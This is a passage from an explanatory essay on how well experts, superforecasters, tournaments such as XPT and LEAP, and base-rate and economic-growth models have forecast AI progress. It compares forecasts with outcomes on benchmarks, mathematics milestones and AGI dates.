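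These effects suggest that most respondents had no settled probabilities and worked out an answer when they saw the question. This is understandable, since the survey took about 15 minutes and many respondents had rarely thought about the subject. The pooled date is therefore uncertain by decades, even before considering how much researchers know about the future. Surveying more people would not remove this uncertainty. The larger sample in 2023 gave a more precise estimate of the average opinion, but the wording of the question still moved that average by 17 years or more.

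Because the wording stayed almost the same, changes between surveys may be more informative than the dates themselves. Between 2016 and 2022 these changes were inconsistent, as the expected date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for automating all occupations moved 28 years later. Since 2022 both dates have moved much earlier, which is better evidence that researchers changed their minds, but their forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, compared with thirteen years for HLMI.

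### The milestones that have come due

Nobody can score the HLMI forecasts yet, but some forecasts for particular tasks can be checked. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year of choosing to try. The dates below are either medians or the dates by which the pooled forecasts gave a 50% chance, and some outcomes are approximate.

| Survey | Task | Forecast date | Outcome |
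|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 |
| 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Not achieved by 2022 |
| 2016 | Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | About 2023 |
| 2016 | Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| 2022 | Write simple Python code from a description | 2027 | 2023 or 2024 |
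| 2023 | Prove theorems publishable in leading mathematics journals | 2045 | 2026 |
| 2024 | Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

If the researchers were well calibrated, about half of all tasks should arrive before their 50% dates. Most of the tasks in the table did, but they are some of the clearest cases and not a random sample, so they can't establish how well calibrated the researchers were. They suggest that the errors depended on the kind of task. The predicted dates were too early for robots handling clothes and too late for AI writing and doing mathematics.

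The forecast for famous mathematical problems was the most wrong. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. VentureBeat reported that the 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve one, until 2050. The median in the December 2024 survey was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026, 21 months after that survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, and in November it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

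A median of 30 years implies about a 4% chance of a solution within 21 months, if the researchers thought the chance was the same every year. Such a low probability is a serious miss, though it would be less surprising as the worst of several dozen forecasts than as the only one. Other forecasters did little better. Todd, who writes about AI timelines and had been more optimistic than most, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict rapid progress in mathematics, but Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

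The mathematics forecast was also hard to reconcile with the same researchers' date for HLMI. They expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2042, but not to solve a famous mathematical problem until twelve years later. The two forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, because a machine could be better than every living mathematician and still take years to solve a particular problem. But they are a strange pair, and another sign that respondents considered each question separately.

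In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem for which nobody could predict when a proof would come. They distinguished progress that takes a lot of work and money, which people can forecast fairly well, from progress that takes a new idea. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will solve a major problem, because they know how hard it is to foresee a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala thought forecasts of AI faced an additional difficulty, because the Riemann hypothesis was a precise statement that only lacked a proof, whereas nobody knew which new ideas AI required, or whether it required any.

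*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the forecasts for essays and factual questions as examples of experts persistently underestimating AI progress. This fairly describes the forecasts for language and mathematics since about 2016, but not the whole record. Simon, Minsky and the most optimistic third of Michie's respondents were too optimistic by decades. Adding thirty years to every prominent forecast would have improved the forecasts in 1970, but would have made the mathematics forecast even worse in 2024. Past errors therefore don't provide a simple correction for new forecasts.

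### Experts in AI, but not in forecasting

The usual objection to these surveys is that AI researchers know how to build AI systems, not how to predict the future. Grace and colleagues make a similar point, and add that researchers may know little about the non-technical influences on AI progress. Research on expert judgement supports the objection. Armstrong and Sotala compared AI timelines with a list of the conditions under which experts perform well or badly. They found only one clearly favourable condition, that people expect errors in such forecasts, and quick feedback, one of the most important conditions, was missing.

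The objection is weaker for questions closer to the researchers' work. Someone who builds language models should know better than an outsider whether AI will soon write a passable essay. Yet the 2022 respondents expected simple Python programming to take until 2027, even though AI systems could already write many short programs at the time of the survey. Because the task was already nearly possible, the error more likely arose because many respondents did not follow work outside their own specialities than because they lacked forecasting skill. A researcher can publish at NeurIPS on statistics or computer vision without ever testing a language model on code.

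It is also unclear who would forecast better than AI researchers. Superforecasters have the skills that AI researchers lack, but Todd, relying partly on forecasts from LEAP, a panel described in the next section, found that they underestimated recent AI progress even more than AI experts did. Staff at leading AI companies know about systems that outsiders have not seen, but they have a financial interest in optimism. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few of them because, as Portfolio explains, their companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws names.

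AI Impacts does not consider the survey forecasts highly reliable, but it defends the surveys on the grounds that policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than a policymaker's own unstated ones. This is a good reason to ask researchers, and the 2023 survey showed that many of them took early dates seriously. But it does not justify planning around 2042 in particular, because a different form of the question would have produced a date many years earlier or later.

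## Forecasting tournaments on AI progress

Forecasting tournaments, unlike most surveys, usually reward participants for being right. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a tournament on AI in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters. He offered $5,000 per question for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests, in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two most important were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best score was about 68%. The forecasters had given scores that high a very low probability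 on both benchmarks.

The MATH result came out on the day the question resolved. If the question had resolved a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. But the Samotsvety group, which Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, had given only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026. Progress was somewhat faster than Hypermind's forecasters expected in recognising actions in videos, but slower in recognising images altered to fool the system.

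Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the second year, which he assesses in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. Metaculus users did slightly better, while the Hypermind forecasters' predictions for MMLU were again far too low. Steinhardt's reasoning was a little worse than his numbers. He identified most of the sources of improvement but forgot that companies would train larger models on more data.

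Sarma and colleagues conclude from this contest that machine-learning researchers improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters did not. The evidence for the researchers' improvement is thin. In the first year nobody collected formal forecasts from them, so Steinhardt relied on hallway conversations. In the second year he had his own two forecasts and those of experts in another tournament, who had forecast scores for 2024, not 2023. He thinks the experts did better partly because they made more effort when they had to give numbers, and partly because those willing to register forecasts were more likely to be right.

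### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who were accurate on short-range questions tended to hold particular views about the distant future.

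The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in teams that combined the two, and finally revised their forecasts one last time. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The institute offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

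*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either AI experts or superforecasters. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The format may partly explain the lack of movement. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant describes a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous members who often took more than a week to reply. Other commenters note that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The experts who finished may therefore have been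 more worried than experts in general.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Many of the questions were about 2050 or 2100, so the institute could not wait for the answers before paying prizes. For questions about years after 2030, it used a method that *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed. In the basic version, the organisers divide good forecasters into two separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. The idea is that someone who expects the other group to research a question carefully can best predict that group's median by doing the same research.

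Forecasters could also match each other's answers without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three agree. If everyone says zero, nobody can gain by switching alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect that modelling would lead them to the same number, they have to do it too. The method therefore requires that some forecasters be conscientious and that others know this.

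Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that resolved within a month, on topics such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first could win money for accuracy, the second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which accounted for each person's whole range of estimates, the first group did slightly better than the second.

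This shows that the prize gets people to try harder, at least on short-range questions, but it doesn't show that the prize corrects an error everyone shares. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 20% chance but expects everyone else to say 2%. The answer most likely to win the prize is 2%. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody should expect a biased answer from people with excellent records. On AI, however, superforecasters' record gives people a reason to expect bias. The 2022 tournament asked participants for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's. They could therefore state an unpopular view without losing the prize, but the prize did not directly reward the accuracy of that view.

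Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score, which measures this skill, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates because the top fifth was only five people. In an analysis written with the institute, Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so their high scores may only show that they know each other's opinions.

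### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
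| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too pessimistic about AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The four outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised all four results. If they count as a single event, the evidence favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. If they had been independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

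Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions.

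Individual forecasters in both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but no more accurate than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. These simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for AI benchmarks. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat predicting no change but not extending the trend.

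The short-range results did not show whose long-range forecasts to trust, as the institute had hoped they would. Short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the long-term risks, so the results give no reason to prefer the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%. Such small probabilities may also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public about human extinction, the median answer was 5% if they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million if they answered in odds after seeing examples of unlikely events. The institute did not test whether this affects experts' or superforecasters' answers as much.

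### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A group of AI enthusiasts forecast benchmarks much better, though over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to forecast where several measures would stand at the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, most of the 421 participants had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

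| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
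| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and only the Cybench forecast was off by as much as 20 points. Some forecasters had expected companies not to publish high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at computer security can also help attackers and might attract scrutiny.

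The forecast for annualised revenue, the rate at which the companies were earning at the end of the year, was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for December was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given $19.2 billion.

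However, the forecasters greatly overestimated how many people would worry about technology. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would do what it did and raise its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters were worse at forecasting AI's effects on the world partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

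These forecasters may have done better than the 2022 participants because they followed AI closely, were optimists in a year of fast progress, or were looking only one year ahead. We can't tell from the survey which of these reasons mattered. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later, so optimism about HLMI was not enough to produce good forecasts.

### The LEAP panel

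In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run for three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* as an attempt to bring precise, checkable forecasts to a debate full of bold claims. Every month the institute questions 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. It puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The topics have included robotics, medicine and how much AI speeds up AI research.

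Many of the forecasts looked too low within a year.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 23% of experts expected AI to have nearly solved the test by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
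| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize problem | Median expert: 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the programming score expected for 2030 soon after the survey closed. The forecast of task length, measured by METR's time horizon, went out of date almost as quickly. The institute collected these answers between 20 April and 11 May 2026. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, up from the previous record of 1.5 hours.

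The forecast for Millennium Prize problems was less clearly wrong. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected it in August and September 2025, about a year before OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. If the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 implies about 6% in the first year. That is low for something that happened, but the median AI researcher in the December 2024 survey had expected to wait about 30 years. The LEAP question was also easier to satisfy, because substantial help from AI was enough. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less.

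In the first three rounds, the institute did not find that staff at AI companies were more optimistic than economists. It compared the professions in pairs on each question about AI progress, and only 7.8% of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but usually expected less progress where the two groups differed.

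### A misreported question

One of LEAP's first questions described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the fastest, AI would write prize-worthy novels and develop new cures for cancer by itself. In the slowest, it would be a useful assistant that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. The institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The experts' average answer for the fastest scenario was 23%. The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

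Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including a blogger called titotal, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panelist could answer 23% because they were sure that about a quarter of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, which would then almost certainly not be the most popular choice. Another could answer 23% because they saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose it. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

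Critics also objected that panelists could not choose anything slower than the "slow" scenario, which still required a lot of progress, including household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so someone who expected almost no progress could still choose "slow". The reply is reasonable, but it means a vote for "slow" could come from someone who expected AI to stall or from someone who expected capable household robots.

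### LEAP's dates for AGI

In spring 2026, the institute asked panelists directly for the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. It also asked what year they expected this, if it happened. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

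In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives by 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. The median superforecaster gave the same 80% chance, but with 2047 instead of 2050. Because these years assume that AGI arrives by 2100, they are earlier than the years by which its overall chance of arriving reaches 50%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

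This is 15 years later than the 2042 date for HLMI in AI Impacts' latest survey, even though HLMI is harder because it includes physical work. The requirements that the system be on sale and that most of the panel agree could explain some of the difference. As with the earlier surveys, much of the rest probably comes from who answered and how the institute worded the question.

The institute had not asked this question before, so we cannot tell from the answers whether panelists had changed their AGI dates. It did repeat a question about AI's impact by 2040, which used a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On that scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters had been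 the group most pessimistic about AI in 2022, but they were now slightly more optimistic than the experts on some questions. For example, they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

### Company leaders and everyone else

The leaders of AI companies have made much bolder predictions than any of these groups. In December 2024 Elon Musk, the head of xAI, wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. That month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Musk was wrong, since at the end of 2025 the best AI system still failed more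 than a quarter of OSWorld's simple computer tasks. The other two dates have not yet passed.

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasters' predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less. Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, though in his view only slightly. He suggests that a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. That allowance is generous, since its upper end triples the waiting time. If longer predictions slip by the same proportion, something a leader expects in two years might take six.

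His ranking also puts the groups roughly in order of optimism. AI moved faster than most people expected during this period, so the optimists were bound to look good. Slow progress would have reversed the ranking. Eighteen months of results can't show whether company leaders have useful inside knowledge or are just habitually optimistic. Company leaders also seldom attach probabilities to their predictions, so nobody can check their calibration.

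Todd included himself in the comparison. As a LEAP panelist in August 2025, he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. He did much better on time horizons, predicting six hours by the end of 2026, about twice what most panelists expected. That forecast seemed on track in October. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, a success that people would miss if they judged forecasters only by benchmark scores.

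### Bias or unpredictability

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. AI did better than forecast on three of Steinhardt's four benchmarks in the first year, on all four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament and on four of the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, although two of those four were very close. If AI progress were simply unpredictable, each result would be equally likely to fall above or below the forecast, and 11 or more of the 13 would fall above it only about 1% of the time. The results are related, so the true figure is higher. But they come from different years and groups of forecasters, so a single surprise cannot account for all of them.

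Todd attributes his low forecasts to two correctable mistakes. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A low score tends to grow by a constant proportion, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months will reach 64% after two and a half years, but someone who expects it to gain two points every six months would forecast 12%.

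This growth must slow as the score approaches 100%, but it is hard to predict when. The AI Digest forecasters expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to keep rising quickly from 72%, partly because benchmark scores often do at that stage, and their forecasts were too high.

Applying a correction for benchmarks to other forecasts would make some of them worse. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in measures of scientific publishing and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. Together with the forecasts of climate technology, this suggests that forecasters underestimate how quickly AI improves at tests, rather than technology in general.

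Some forecasters have corrected this bias. Steinhardt did so within a year, and Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he recognised his mistakes in late 2025. The LEAP panel has been slower. By spring 2026 the institute had published evidence that its experts were substantially underestimating AI progress, but their median forecast for time horizons was still only slightly above a result METR published before the survey closed. Even an unbiased forecaster would have had trouble with MATH in 2022, when a single model raised the best score from 7% to 50% on the day of the deadline.

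Better benchmark forecasts would not settle when AGI will arrive, because people also disagree about what benchmarks show. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who was arguing at the time that AGI was several decades away. An important part of their disagreement was how much a high benchmark score indicates about the ability to do real work. The 2022 tournament will provide one crude test of AGI forecasts, because participants estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

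## Estimates from base rates, economic growth and interest rates

Some researchers have avoided disputes about benchmarks by using almost no evidence about AI systems. They start from how long ambitious research projects take, how the world economy has grown since the Stone Age, or what bond investors seem to expect.

### Seventy years without AGI

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimates how likely AGI is in the years ahead, given only that researchers began trying to build it in 1956 and have not yet succeeded. It defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

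Davidson began with the *rule of succession*, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the first trial. After *n* real failures, one of the *n* + 2 observations is a success, so the chance of success the next year is 1/(*n* + 2).

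For AGI, this rule gives absurd results. Before any research had begun, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. The answer also depends on the length of a trial. If each month rather than each year counts as a trial, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose *p*, the chance of success in the first year. The imaginary record then contains one success in 1/*p* observations, and after *n* failures the chance for the next year is

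1 / (*n* + 1/*p*)

If *p* is 1/300, the imaginary record is one success and 299 failures. Seventy real failures, from 1957 to 2026, bring the total to 370 observations, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/370. (This assumes that AGI has not arrived, which some people now dispute.) The chance that all of the next ten years fail is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/379, or about 2.6%. With Laplace's *p* of 1/2, the same calculation gives 10/81, or about 12%.

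The table shows how the ten-year figure depends on *p* and the year serious efforts began. Davidson's main alternative to 1956 was 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable.

| Chance in the first year (*p*) | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12% | 27% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The start date matters much less when *p* is small. For someone who expected AGI to take centuries, 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, whereas with *p* at 1/2 they lower it from 50% to 1.4%. A very low probability now therefore has to come mostly from a belief that AGI was extremely hard to begin with, rather than from the years of failure so far.

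Davidson used four reference classes to choose *p*, although he considered all the resulting arguments fairly weak. He thought the most relevant class was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Since a list of successes leaves out the failures, he assumed only a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of effort, which gives a *p* of about 1/300. A more optimistic assumption, 50% within 50 years, gives about 1/50.

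Two other classes set upper limits. If history contains only two technological changes as large as AGI would be, *p* should be below 1/130. If *p* were above 1/100 for every transformative technology that scientists were pursuing in 2020, we should expect implausibly many of them each decade. The last class was notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year. It had the best data, but Davidson thought it the least informative about AGI. It is also out of date, because a base rate is only useful while the process behind it stays the same, and AI solved hundreds of open problems in 2026.

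Davidson chose a range for *p* of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. Counting from 1956, this gave about a 4% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. He then replaced calendar years with growth in either the total amount of AI research or the computing power used to develop the largest systems. His central estimates rose to 8% and 15%, because both quantities were growing so fast that many more "trials" would fit into those 16 years. His final estimate, which averaged these approaches and included a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18% by 2036.

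A critic responding to *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at AGI, let alone give it a probability. Davidson argues that the trials need not be real, because the formula is one way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might require. When he instead modelled AGI as a series of steps, the yearly probabilities were within a factor of two of the formula's after a few decades. This answers the objection about trials but does not determine the value of *p*.

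The method also doesn't take into account what AI systems can already do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term estimates too high, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 it probably makes them too low, because the formula leaves out all the progress since 2021.

### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

Davidson's simplest version treats every year since 1956 alike, but technological progress and economic growth have accelerated over the long run. Some researchers have tried to extrapolate that acceleration, which leads to a strange mathematical result.

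A population that grows by a constant percentage doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. Suppose instead that its growth rate is proportional to its size. Each time the population doubles, it grows twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, then 12.5. However many of these periods one adds, the total never exceeds 200 years, so the population would double infinitely often within 200 years. In symbols, if *N* is the population and

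d*N*/d*t* = *aN*²

then *N* = 1/(*a*(*t*₀ − *t*)), which becomes infinite at the date *t*₀. This is the same kind of curve, a hyperbola, that implied infinitely large warships by the late 1860s.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population should be better at overcoming natural hazards and should grow faster. They did not assume that growth was exactly proportional to population, but the data implied that it very nearly was. Their equation for the population in year *t* was

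*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

In von Foerster's equation, the population becomes infinite when *t* reaches 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, with a statistical margin of about five and a half years either way. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and used the equation to attract attention.

The date passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. The table compares the equation with approximate actual populations.

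| Year | Equation | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

The forecast did well for more than three decades. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, the data diverged from the curve around 2000.

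The world's population fell below the forecast because its growth had started slowing decades earlier. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and later fell by half. The equation required growth to keep rising, from 1.7% a year in 1968 to 3.7% in 2000 and 10% in 2017. But the population had been above the forecast, so it took about three decades of slowing growth to fall below it. Anyone who checked only the total in 1990 would have concluded that the forecast was on track.

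Falling birth rates are a better explanation for the equation's failure than its omission of limited resources, which *End of the world in 2026?* suggests was the cause. For most of history, extra output fed more people, and more people produced more output and ideas. Over the last century or so, women in most of the world began to have fewer children even as living standards rose, a change economists call the demographic transition. This broke the loop the equation depended on, without any general shortage of food.

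### Roodman's model of world output

Economic output accelerated even more than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) describes world output up to 1973 as growing roughly with the square of population, because output per person was rising too. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, therefore modelled the value of everything the world produces, using estimates covering 10,000 BCE to 2019. The earliest figures are very rough. The first, $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, comes from multiplying 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400.

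Roodman explains the acceleration with an example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, physical capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units of each input instead of one, taking each from 2 to 6. Output rises to 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase after the first generation's fourfold one.

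Technology can make growth explosive because everyone can use the same idea at once, whereas only one person at a time can use a particular drill. Standard growth models don't produce this explosion because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of how much a society invests in it. Roodman finds it more plausible that investment affects the rate.

His model adds random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention can change the course of history. Growth explodes before 3000 BCE in some simulated histories and has still not exploded by 5000 CE in others. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, an explosion is practically certain. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* uses the same model to give a more realistic milestone,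 a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing at least 30% a year by 2043.

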